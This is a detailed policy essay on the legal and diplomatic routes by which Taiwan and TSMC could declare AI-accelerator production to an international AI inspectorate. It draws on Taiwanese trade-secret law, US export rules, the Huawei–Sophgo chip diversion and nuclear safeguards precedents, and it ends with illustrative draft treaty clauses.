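The National Security Act (*國家安全法*) adds heavier penalties for a smaller group of secrets. As amended in 2022, it covers "national core key technologies", technologies whose loss to outsiders would seriously damage Taiwan's security, industrial competitiveness or economy. Offenders may face five to 12 years in prison. The cabinet must announce each technology. According to the Taipei Times, the first list, of December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip processes of 14 nanometres and finer and the packaging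 technology that joins different chips together. *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, a law firm's sponsored article in Managing IP, gives a total of 42 designated items by the end of November 2025.

Article 3 prohibits certain acts on behalf of a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force, or any organisation that one of them sets up or effectively controls. An inspectorate that governments created by treaty might well count as such an organisation, especially if Beijing were among them. Even if it didn't, the article's second paragraph prohibits the same acts by anyone who intends to use the secret outside Taiwan.

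Article 3 covers only four kinds of act: obtaining a secret by theft, deception or other improper means; copying, using or leaking it without authorisation or beyond what was authorised; keeping it after the owner has ordered its deletion; and knowingly receiving it from someone who did any of these. If TSMC authorises a disclosure and stays within its contracts, Article 3 doesn't apply. At a 2024 forum, Jeremy Chang, who directs semiconductor policy research at a Taiwanese government-backed think tank, said the Act is aimed at economic spies and is not an export control, according to Focus Taiwan.

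The lawyers 曾 and 黃 (2025) warn in *台灣國家安全法與國家核心關鍵技術* that the National Security Act's restrictions may apply when Taiwanese companies do business or exchange technology with foreign ones. Attempted violations are also punishable, according to Chambers' legal guide *Investing In... 2026* (2026).

The case over TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows how Taiwan's courts apply these rules. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chipmaking equipment. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential technical information to help his new employer win more orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. He photographed and copied what they showed him, according to Courthouse News' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. The material concerned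 the 2-nanometre and 14-nanometre processes.

Prosecutors indicted Chen in August 2025, and the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced him to ten years in April 2026, The Standard reported. Three other former TSMC employees received two to six years. The court also ordered Tokyo Electron's subsidiary to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury for failing to supervise Chen. The subsidiary was the first company prosecutors had indicted under the Act over core key technologies. On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals by Chen and Chen Wei-chieh, who had received the six-year sentence. Tokyo Electron says it found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology reached anyone else.

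Tokyo Electron is a TSMC supplier from a friendly country, so a friendly recipient is no defence. But Chen was collecting information about how TSMC makes its chips. Nobody could learn that from a count of finished packages, and a court seems unlikely to treat the count as a core key technology. A file that also gave the yield at each step would be riskier to send. An inspectorate should therefore ask for quantities and leave process data in the plant.

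The Act would deter whistleblowers more than it would deter TSMC. Wasil and colleagues count insiders among the ways to detect violations, and an insider brought about the end of Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. A TSMC engineer who discovered a hidden production run could prove it most easily with internal documents, some of which would describe protected processes. Article 3 makes no exception for whistleblowers, so she could violate it by sending those documents, without TSMC's authorisation, to a body that the Act might treat as foreign.

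### What Washington asked for in 2021

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies for much of the information an AI inspectorate would want. In its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked chipmakers which process nodes they offered and what they had sold since 2019, by intended use. For the products with the largest backlogs, it asked for the past month's sales, where the products were fabricated and packaged, and the top three customers with each one's share. It also asked about inventories, lead times, spare capacity and how companies chose between customers when they couldn't supply them all.

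Commerce asked chip buyers separate questions about what they had bought, what they wanted and what they expected to get. It could therefore compare buyers' answers with sellers', and one of its stated aims was to find inconsistent signals about demand.

A company with secrets to protect had to file one version marked confidential, with the legal basis for withholding it, and another without the secrets for the public file. The deadline was 8 November. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies did not respond, "we have other tools in our tool box" (Gadgets 360, 2021). The best known of these tools was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute.

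Taiwan's government tried to satisfy both sides. The economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said the request was voluntary and that American officials had promised not to leak the data, according to Taiwan News. Her ministry said Taiwanese chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters, "TSMC absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data," according to the Taipei Times. An individual investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop the company from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

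The opposition KMT accused President Tsai Ing-wen of giving in to Washington. One of its legislators, William Tseng, said that the request contravened Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Act, according to the Taipei Times. This argument was weak because Article 2 only defines a trade secret. The party's caucus whip, Alex Fai, raised a more serious concern, that TSMC could lose its competitive edge if it disclosed its processes, orders and inventory. He also said that the government would surely have refused the same request from Beijing. He was probably right, and an inspectorate with Chinese staff would face a stronger version of that objection.

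TSMC filed three documents on 5 November. Two contained confidential business information and were closed to the public. In the third, the public questionnaire, TSMC gave the shares of different chip types in its production and revenue for 2019 and 2020. The questionnaire left out customers' names, inventories and the main bottlenecks, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). TSMC told Caixin that it had disclosed no customer-specific information anywhere in its response, but would not say what the restricted documents contained.

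Critics in China expressed dismay that TSMC had complied at all. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance*, saw little threat in the submission and called it standard practice.

More than 150 companies eventually answered the US Department of Commerce's request for information. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* gave only combined findings, such as a fall in buyers' median inventory of the scarcest chips from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. Commerce also said it was going back to companies that had not replied or had answered less fully than their peers, but it did not name them.

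This is the nearest precedent for an inspectorate. TSMC sent confidential business information to a foreign government, and Taiwan needed no new law to allow it. But an inspectorate would want the figures every quarter, along with the customers' names that TSMC says it withheld. Commerce could also threaten TSMC with American law, whereas an inspectorate would have only the powers governments gave it.

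### What TSMC didn't know about its customer

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American export rules blocked further sales. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US Commerce Department and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

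The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the quantity at more than two million dies, and Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million.

TSMC's records would have shown the design, the number of wafers and the customer's name, but they did not show who was behind the customer. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about a chip's final use and user. That is true of any foundry, but it does not fully excuse TSMC, which had reason to ask more questions. Sophgo was linked to a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines and had no record of selling AI chips on this scale, and TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei itself.

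TSMC's production figures would still have been correct for an inspectorate, because its wafer records included the dies, although under Sophgo's name instead of Huawei's. Inspectors who compared those records with what Sophgo's customers declared would have found a very large number of dies unaccounted for, even without knowing that Huawei was involved.

By most accounts, the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained left TSMC unpackaged, and Huawei had them assembled into accelerators in China. A count of TSMC's CoWoS packages would not have included them, so an inspectorate that counted only finished packages might have missed them. It would also need a count of the large dies that leave TSMC unpackaged.

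The US government reacted first, telling TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending Chinese customers certain AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometres or finer. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its export blacklist, and the Commerce Department also issued new rules for every foundry. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### The American foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its foundry due-diligence rule on 16 January 2025. The rule requires a foundry that makes a logic chip on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer to presume that the chip is an AI accelerator that needs an American export licence for restricted destinations. It applies to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because they use American equipment and software.

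A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on a list of approved companies, which includes Nvidia and AMD, or has provisional "authorised" status. Otherwise, either the foundry must package the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company must package it. Whoever packages the chip must also attest that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.) The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Sophgo could not have met these conditions just by describing its chip as harmless.

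The rule also requires a foundry that relies on a designer's authorised status to collect information about that designer on a standard form and to report to the bureau every quarter on its sales to the designer. This is the closest existing model for regular declarations by a foundry to an inspectorate. TSMC has to gather the information anyway, so sending it to a second recipient would add little work.

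But the reports mostly cover the customers that the US government knows least about. The reporting requirement does not apply to approved designers such as Nvidia, which account for most accelerators. Copies of every report would therefore help an inspectorate find another company like Sophgo, but would provide very little information about the total number of accelerators.

The rule's status in late 2026 is less certain. It took effect as an interim final rule, before the bureau had finished taking comments. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, which the bureau had issued the same week as the foundry rule, but it left the foundry rule in place. Under the original text, designers from Taiwan and most American allies had authorised status automatically until 13 April 2026, after which they had to apply for approval to keep it. The bureau may since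 have changed that timetable or its enforcement. The bureau can also amend the rule without asking Taipei, so an inspectorate that depended on the reports could lose them.

### Taiwan's own blacklist

In June 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities added 601 organisations from several countries to the list of buyers to which Taiwanese companies need a permit to export strategic high-tech goods. The additions included Huawei, SMIC (China's largest foundry) and several of their subsidiaries.

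In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants, and the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated. Its *調査報告* (investigation report) warned that Taiwan could face American retaliation if Washington thought it was helping China advance its technology. The investigators obtained files from the trade, investment and technology authorities and published a version of their report. Taiwan's government therefore already has some practice showing such files to an outside reviewer, though only a Taiwanese one.

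Now that Huawei and SMIC are listed, every application to supply them creates a record that an inspectorate could request. The listing would not have caught Sophgo, which ordered in its own name.

It also leaves a gap between goods and knowledge. Kim Mi-yong, a former US export-control official, told the forum at which Chang spoke that Taiwan's two sets of rules don't match. According to the Taipei Times, she said the core-technology list is about protecting "key technologies", while the permit system comes from the Foreign Trade Act, which is worded differently. That Act controls strategic goods, so an inspectorate that relied on permit files would see shipments of chips but could miss an engineer's help in making them.

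### What Taiwan would have to change

TSMC could start sending an inspectorate its own totals now, and could add figures for individual customers as those customers agreed. Taiwan's legislature would probably have to pass a statute, or amend the Foreign Trade Act, to compel foundries and packaging companies to declare their output of large AI dies and accelerators.

The same statute could deal with the other obstacles. It could protect the officials who pass on a declaration by stating that the declaration is due cause under the Trade Secrets Act, and it could state that the declaration counts as authorised disclosure under Article 3 of the National Security Act. Customers' contracts would be harder to deal with. If they permit only disclosures that a court or a government orders, the statute should require TSMC to give the data to Taiwan's government, which would then send it abroad. Some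 contracts may also come under American law, and Washington's support would help with those.

Article 2 of the National Security Act forbids anyone to leak, deliver or pass on official secrets for a foreign country or an organisation it sets up, and its wording makes no exception for authorised transfers. Permit files and end-use statements may well be official secrets. A court would probably not convict an official who sent them to an inspectorate every quarter on the cabinet's instructions, but officials should not have to rely on that.

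Taiwan would also need a remedy if the inspectorate leaked trade secrets. Its trade-secrets law punishes unauthorised disclosure and lets foreign companies sue, even those from countries that don't recognise Taiwan. But inspectors from international bodies normally have legal immunity, as the IAEA's do in Taiwan, so a Taiwanese prosecutor could not charge an inspector who sold Nvidia's order book unless that immunity was waived. The inspectorate would have to agree in advance either to waive it or to pay compensation itself. Without that promise, TSMC's customers would have good reason to oppose the law.

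## Choosing who signs and who transmits the data

Suppose TSMC finishes 2 million accelerators in a quarter, but the file that reaches the AI inspectorate lists only 1.9 million. Who signed the agreement and who handled the file determine who could have removed the other 100,000 and who would have to explain the gap. At least six routes are possible, but none exists yet, so the table describes how each would probably work.

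| Route | Legal basis | Who could edit or withhold the data | On-site checks | Who answers for a false report | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party agreement | Agreement between the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO, plus a Taiwanese statute | TSMC and Taiwan's government | Yes | Taiwan's government | The inspectorate's members never approve it |
| Copies from Washington | American export-control law | TSMC and the US government | No | Washington, for what it passes on | Washington filters the data or stops sending it |
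| Contract with TSMC | Private law and customers' consent | TSMC | If the contract and Taiwan's government allow them | TSMC, in damages | TSMC refuses to sign or renew |
| Taiwanese pledge | Public declaration, ideally with a statute behind it | TSMC and Taiwan's government | By invitation | Taiwan's government, but only politically | A later government narrows the pledge |
| Special membership | The inspectorate's founding treaty | TSMC and Taiwan's government | Yes, as for other members | Taiwan, as a member | Beijing rejects the category during drafting |
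| Reporting through Beijing | China's membership | Taiwan's government, then Beijing | Only if Taipei admits inspectors | Beijing, on paper | No data arrives |

### A three-party agreement with the United States

An agreement between the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO would most closely copy the nuclear arrangement. Its legal basis would be the Taiwan Relations Act's provisions for new dealings through AIT, and a Taiwanese statute requiring TSMC to report.

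AIT and TECRO still make agreements that contain real obligations. The United States and Taiwan reached their latest tariff deal under their auspices, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In one clause, which works like a small declaration, AIT and TECRO agreed that TECRO would give AIT, in writing, a price ceiling connected with Taiwan's WTO tariff schedule, the method of calculating it and a detailed explanation. If AIT raises concerns, TECRO must address them "expeditiously". A chip declaration would need the same parts, plus somebody with the right to check the declared data.

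Neither AIT nor TECRO would need to employ chip experts. Under the 2013 nuclear agreement, AIT can act through five American departments and agencies, including Commerce and Energy, and TECRO can act through Taiwan's nuclear regulator. For chips, TECRO could act through Taiwan's economics ministry.

If the file was 100,000 accelerators short, the inspectorate could send people to examine TSMC's books, and Taiwan's government would have to explain the difference. Taipei should send the file directly to the inspectorate, with a copy to Washington, so that the United States could add pressure but couldn't change the figures.

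The hardest step is getting the inspectorate to sign. The IAEA only had to continue its existing agreements, but an inspectorate with Beijing among its founders would have to vote to enter a new one. The agreement would then last only as long as both Washington and Taipei wanted it. Either AIT or TECRO can end their nuclear agreement on a year's notice, and they would probably want a similar exit clause in this one.

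### Copies of what Washington receives

The United States could skip the new agreement and pass on reports that it already collects from TSMC under its foundry rule. Taiwan's government would not sign anything, and the inspectorate could avoid the question of Taiwan's status because it would receive an American document from an American official.

American export-control law generally keeps company filings confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The Secretary could probably approve their release to an inspectorate, and could reverse that decision just as easily.

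The United States would be a poor choice to transmit production totals because American companies buy most of the accelerators. If it wanted to hide a data centre, it could leave 100,000 chips out of the totals. Even if it never did, China would have good reason to suspect it. TSMC could be liable under American law for lying to the Commerce Department, but it would have made no promise to the inspectorate, and the inspectorate would gain no right to visit a plant.

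As a precaution, TSMC could send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of each file on the day it reports to Washington. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a figure. If the file includes a long random number, the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. With the hash, the inspectorate would know that a file existed and could check whether Washington had passed it on intact, but it still wouldn't know whether TSMC's figures were true.

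### A contract with TSMC

International organisations regularly sign contracts with companies. An inspectorate could sign one with TSMC without a signature from Taipei, Washington or Beijing. Some verification proposals already give companies the main role. Scher and Thiergart's list of measures includes a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer of components and where they store them.

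The contract could include audits, as contracts between manufacturers and their customers often do. Taiwan's government could still refuse visas to inspectors, or warn TSMC that the National Security Act covered what they wanted to see.

TSMC could leave out the 100,000 accelerators more easily under a contract with the inspectorate than under an agreement between governments, because no official would handle the file. The inspectorate could sue or go to arbitration, but a tribunal would base damages on the money it lost because of the false figure, which is probably none. The contract should therefore fix a penalty in advance. Governments could add a much larger penalty by refusing to import accelerators without the inspectorate's certificate, if they were prepared to go without the chips.

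TSMC would also need a reason to sign. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an inspecting agency for AI. TSMC would similarly fear exposing its customers' trade secrets. It might sign if its largest customers asked it to, but it would probably drop the contract if they changed their minds.

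### A pledge from Taipei

Taiwan's government could announce publicly that it will declare its chip output and admit inspectors. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. That ruling concerned a state, so whether it would apply here depends on whether Taiwan is one, a question those involved want to avoid. A Taiwanese statute would bind Taiwan's officials and TSMC whether or not Taiwan is a state.

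Taiwan already has a similar position in Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI. The State Department lists 25 signatories to the group's declaration and lists Taiwan separately as a "Non-Signatory Participant", according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Taiwan supports the group's principles through a joint statement it signed with the United States in January, and it sent a deputy minister to the group's summit in June, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign the declaration later, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

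Pax Silica shows that Taiwan can take part in an international AI arrangement without signing its main text. It is a weak precedent in other ways, because the United States runs the group and the declaration commits governments to principles, which is a much smaller commitment than inspection. Inspection would also require the inspectors' organisation to accept an invitation to visit.

A pledge would let inspectors look for the missing 100,000 accelerators for as long as Taiwan allowed it. If they found that a report was false, they could publish that finding, but Taiwan would have broken no agreement with them. A new president or a legislature worried about trade secrets could restrict their access.

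### The draft agreement of November 2025

Researchers who study AI agreements have paid much more attention to counting chips than to Taiwan's status. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting fabrication plants. The comparison leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

Only one detailed proposal appears to set out a role for Taiwan. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft agreement with a commentary. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and tracked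 every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A technical body would act as an inspectorate under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

The articles give Taiwan no special treatment, but in the commentary Scher and colleagues suggest that it adhere to the agreement without joining. Taiwan would make formal arrangements, or declare that it considered itself bound. It would also accept routine inspections and challenge inspections, which follow a specific suspicion. Scher and colleagues cite the trilateral nuclear agreement and say that "a similar arrangement could be worked out". Their proposal includes both a pledge and a possible three-party agreement, and doesn't choose between them.

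The commentary is wrong to describe Taiwan as adhering to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "without having signed it". According to President Obama's January 2014 letter to Congress, the Republic of China ratified the treaty in 1970. Taiwan's authorities have said that they will continue to abide by it, and the United States regards them as bound. The description is closer to present practice, however, since most governments do not treat Taiwan as a party today.

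The error matters because it makes the precedent look more useful than it is. In the nuclear case, Taiwan promised to keep obligations it had accepted by ratifying a treaty. For AI, it would have no earlier treaty to keep, so its declaration would have to create the obligation. According to the same letter, the Republic of China ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, after it had lost its UN seat but while Washington still recognised it. Losing the seat had not ended its ability to ratify treaties, but Taiwan now lacks American recognition, so it could not simply repeat what it did in 1972.

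The draft's other articles would cause Taiwan more trouble than this mistake. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chipmaking capacity that could be dangerous without supervision. If Taiwan adhered without joining, it would not be a party. Article VI also presumes against selling non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them, including packaging equipment. Read literally, the draft would allow inspectors into TSMC's plants while cutting off the plants' supply of new tools.

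Treating Taiwan as a party for this purpose would only partly help. Even between parties, sales of chipmaking machines need the consensus of the Executive Council, so Beijing could block TSMC's purchases. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Beijing might argue instead that Taiwan already belongs to a party because it belongs to China. Accepting that argument would remove the presumption against selling chips to Taiwan, but it would also settle the question of Taiwan's status in Beijing's favour.

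Article X would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues include this because neither country would trust the other's word or a secretariat's summary. They also promise to protect commercial secrets, but that promise would mean little to TSMC if China received all the data. Taiwan's government would in effect be sending Beijing a list of TSMC's customers and their orders. Under the 1971 nuclear agreement, by contrast, the IAEA sends its inventories to Taipei and Washington.

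Taiwan would also have fewer protections than a party. A party can reject individual members of a challenge inspection team, faces at most 20 such inspections a year, and can use the dispute settlement procedure. The draft does not clearly extend any of these to an adherent. Article XII allows military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort, against parties and non-parties that pursue superintelligence. It forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing doesn't regard Taiwan as foreign territory. The Council would review a strike afterwards, but its decisions generally need consensus, so Beijing could probably block a finding against itself.

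These problems do not make adherence without membership a bad idea. Scher and colleagues present their text as an example for negotiators to revise, and they noticed a problem that other proposals do not address. But a sentence in the commentary would not be enough to protect Taiwan. The articles on supply, data and the use of force would each need an exception for it.

### A special category of membership

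The founding treaties of the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission let Taiwan join without calling it a state, the first as a customs territory and the second as a fishing entity. An inspectorate's treaty could have a similar category for territories that run their own export controls and make more than a set number of accelerators a year. Taiwan would accept the treaty through a separate instrument and then report like any other member.

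If Taiwan were a member, its own delegation would file the declaration. If the declaration left out 100,000 accelerators, the inspectorate would follow the same procedure as it would for France or Japan, and Taiwan could answer the charge itself. Membership would also normally entitle Taiwan to the inspectorate's findings. Under the other routes, somebody would have to negotiate access to them separately.

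The category would be very hard to create because it has to be in the founding treaty, and Beijing is unlikely to overlook a clause obviously written for Taiwan. A treaty without Beijing could easily include the clause, but it would leave out one of the two countries that most need checking. The most likely failure is that negotiators drop the category without replacing it, perhaps late in the talks, to get Beijing's signature.

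### Reporting through Beijing

Sending the data through Beijing would follow UN practice, so the legal basis would be simple. But Taipei would first have to give Beijing TSMC's records, and Taiwanese law punishes disclosing trade secrets for use in mainland China more heavily than disclosing them for use in Taiwan.

Contact across the strait on technical subjects is possible. President Obama's letter mentions that Taiwan's authorities had established relations with mainland officials on nuclear safety. But sharing reactor safety information doesn't give either side control over what the other reports. If Taiwan's chip data went through Beijing, Taipei could withhold it, and Beijing could edit whatever it received. If inspectors asked to see the chip plants, Beijing could approve the visit but would have no means of arranging it.

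Beijing would formally be responsible for the missing 100,000 accelerators, but could truthfully say it had never counted them. This dispute probably would not arise, because Taipei would send nothing and Beijing would leave the entry blank or file an estimate.

A weaker version could work, in which Taiwan sends its data directly to the inspectorate, which then publishes the totals under a name or heading that Beijing accepts, as the IAEA does. Beijing would have a say in the wording but would not handle the data.

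### What can replace supplier rights

The nuclear model includes a supplier's right to inspect, which has no equivalent for chips. The United States had the right to inspect Taiwan's reactors and fuel because it supplied them. It could lend that right to the IAEA and take it back if the IAEA left. The 2013 agreement still gives the United States close control. Taiwan may store separated plutonium only where both sides agree, and it may not send supplied material abroad without agreement. Key controls continue even if the agreement ends.

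With accelerators, Taiwan is the supplier and American companies are the customers. Their purchases give the US government no right to enter TSMC's factories, so it has no such right to lend to an inspectorate.

The United States controls exports of the American chip designs, software and machines that TSMC depends on, and already uses those controls, through its foundry rule, to require reports. It could go further and allow TSMC access to those tools only if the company admits inspectors.

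This would be strong pressure, but export controls mainly let a government forbid sales and punish companies. They don't give inspectors access to factories in Taiwan or bind Taiwanese courts. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced Nvidia chips since 2022, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Four years later, sending them from Taiwan to China without American permission was still not a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn sellers about American rules, but prosecutors had to find another offence to charge.

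That is now changing. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reported in October 2026 that the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, plans to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to Taiwan's control list, which would make such shipments a criminal offence. Kung gave no date, but he linked the change to commitments in the 2026 trade agreement. So Washington can get Taiwan to enforce American chip policy, but here it needed a trade deal, and Taiwan will have to enforce the policy through its own law.

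Using export controls against TSMC would also hurt the United States. In 1988 the United States could threaten Taiwan's fuel supply with little harm to itself, but cutting TSMC off from American tools would stop the production of Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain, and the Stimson Center describes the dependence as mutual. Washington might cut TSMC off if the company were secretly arming a rival, but nobody in Taipei would expect it to do so over a late quarterly report.

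Other countries hold some of the leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The Dutch and South Korean governments could agree with Washington on shared controls. Scher and Thiergart include that option but warn that it is hard to protect against a country later breaking the agreement.

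American rights over Taiwan's nuclear programme no longer depend on supply either, which is the best reply to the objection that the nuclear and chip cases differ. Under the 2013 agreement, everything nuclear in Taiwan counts as American-supplied, so Washington's right to take over inspections if the IAEA leaves depends on Taiwan's consent. Taiwan could agree to treat every accelerator TSMC makes the same way, and American inspectors could then take over if the inspectorate withdrew.

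This reply is legally correct, because a right of entry can come from an agreement as well as from a sale of uranium. But Taiwan had a reason to agree in 2013, because American law required an agreement before significant nuclear exports. Washington would have to offer or threaten something else to get an agreement on chips.

Tariffs are one possibility. The trade deal announced in January 2026 cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to 250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. A company building a chip plant in the United States can import 2.5 times its planned capacity from Taiwan tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times its actual American production afterwards. Washington could reserve these quotas for companies that accept inspection. If TSMC refused, American buyers would bear part of the cost. But a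 tariff does much less damage than a ban on tools, so the threat is easier to believe.

The United States is home to TSMC's largest customers, so Congress could also require Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to include inspection in their contracts with TSMC. Washington could then give the inspectorate the buyers' inspection rights instead of the supplier's. These contracts would cover the large majority of accelerators but not those made for a customer like Sophgo, so the inspectorate would still need Taiwan's statute for the rest.

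American leverage over Taiwan may grow as chip production moves to the United States. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion there, including in packaging plants, according to the China Money Network report. Washington can admit inspectors to plants in Arizona under its own law, and the more chips those plants make, the less the United States would lose in a dispute with Taipei. For now, the most important packaging lines are in Taiwan.

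Export controls, tariffs and buyers' contracts could together give Taiwan enough reason to sign. Once it has signed, they are a poorer substitute for supplier rights. The United States could have stopped sending Taiwan uranium without shutting down its own industry, but restricting the chip trade could harm that industry.

### Matching the route to the data

At first, a contract could have TSMC report quarterly totals of finished accelerators and of large dies that leave TSMC unpackaged, because this would need no new law. Once a three-party agreement is in force, Taiwan's government should take over the declaration, because the inspectorate could then hold the government accountable for it.

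Sharing figures for individual customers requires the three-party agreement and its statute from the start, so that TSMC doesn't have to ask each customer for consent. The statute should also comply with the 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Article 4.4 bars Taiwan from making American companies hand over proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there, though it leaves some room for regulators and courts. Requiring TSMC to report quantities should be easier to defend than requiring Nvidia to explain its designs. The inspectorate should keep the customer figures to itself, which rules out a clause like Article X of the 2025 draft.

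Yield data should stay in the plant, where inspectors can read it under the three-party agreement or, until there is one, at Taipei's invitation. On the same visits, they could compare TSMC's declarations with its production records.

The US government is best placed to pass on the information it collects about unfamiliar chip designers under its foundry rule, since even an incomplete file can reveal a suspicious customer. Taiwan's government could pledge to provide its own export permits, end-use statements and customs statistics. The inspectorate would use these records mainly to check other figures, so it could manage, with some inconvenience, if it lost them for a few months after an election.

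Special membership would be the best way for Taiwan to get information back, such as warnings about smugglers. If negotiators can't get Taiwan that membership, the three-party agreement should include a written promise to send it those warnings.

The totals also need a check that doesn't come from TSMC. If TSMC left 100,000 of 2 million accelerators out of its books, its contract report, Taipei's declaration and Washington's copy would all show 1.9 million. Nvidia and the other buyers would have paid for all 2 million, so their purchase records should go to the inspectorate separately, through the buyers' home governments.

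## Drafting a three-party agreement for chip data

Negotiators could reuse much of the nuclear agreements for a chip-data agreement between the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO. Some clauses would work badly if copied unchanged, because nuclear fuel arrives in Taiwan and stays for decades, while accelerators leave within weeks. The clauses below are an original exercise to show what would have to change. No government, company or international body has proposed them, and all their numbers are illustrative.

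### Parties, name and starting date

> Article 1. The parties are the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO. AIT and TECRO sign on behalf of the authorities they represent.\
> Article 2. "The territory" means the territory of the authorities TECRO represents. No name that a party uses under this agreement affects any position on the territory's status.\
> Article 3. This agreement takes effect when TECRO confirms in writing that companies in the territory have a legal duty to supply the data.

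The trilateral agreement names the "Government of the Republic of China" as a party. The United States could not sign an agreement with that wording today, so Articles 1 and 2 of the draft use the wording of the 2013 nuclear agreement. The inspectorate could still use a different name for Taiwan in its own reports, as the IAEA does.

Section 32 of the trilateral agreement allowed inspections to begin as soon as the three parties had signed. That was suitable in 1971 because the IAEA already had a list of safeguarded items in Taiwan. The draft leaves this provision out because an inspectorate that began before Taiwan passed its reporting statute would depend on TSMC's goodwill, and its first figures would be a poor baseline for later ones. The draft also omits section 33's link to a cooperation agreement, because Washington and Taipei have no equivalent agreement on chips.

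### What Taiwan declares, and when

> Article 4. By the 14th of each month, TECRO must declare to the inspectorate how many accelerator packages companies in the territory began, scrapped and completed in the previous month, and how many large AI dies left the territory unpackaged. It must list the serial number of every item that left.
>
> Article 5. TECRO must send the declaration directly to the inspectorate and copy the totals to AIT at the same time. AIT does not need to approve the figures.
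>
> Article 6. AIT must ensure that buyers under American jurisdiction report the accelerators they receive, by serial number, on the same dates.

Article 4 adapts section 11 of the IAEA's text, which calls for quantities, dates, senders and recipients. Unlike the nuclear notices, which mostly record imports into Taiwan, Article 4's declarations would record exports. Other governments would have to account for the accelerators after export, so Article 6 gives the United States a duty of its own.

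Under the nuclear agreement, Washington and Taipei notify the IAEA jointly. Joint filing of chip data would let American officials delay a declaration about American companies' purchases, so under Article 5 of the draft, TECRO files alone.

Reporting has to be monthly to be useful as a warning. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their chip registers every 90 days. In Epoch AI's model, an accelerator ships about eight weeks after packaging, so one packaged on 1 January would ship in late February. If declarations were due two weeks after each reporting period, a monthly one would reach the inspectorate by 14 February, before the accelerator shipped, but a quarterly one would arrive in mid-April.

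Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice and prior approval for every chip transfer. The nuclear agreement has a similar condition for sending fuel to a third country. The draft does not require approval, because such a requirement would let the inspectorate, and any government with enough influence over it, veto TSMC's exports.

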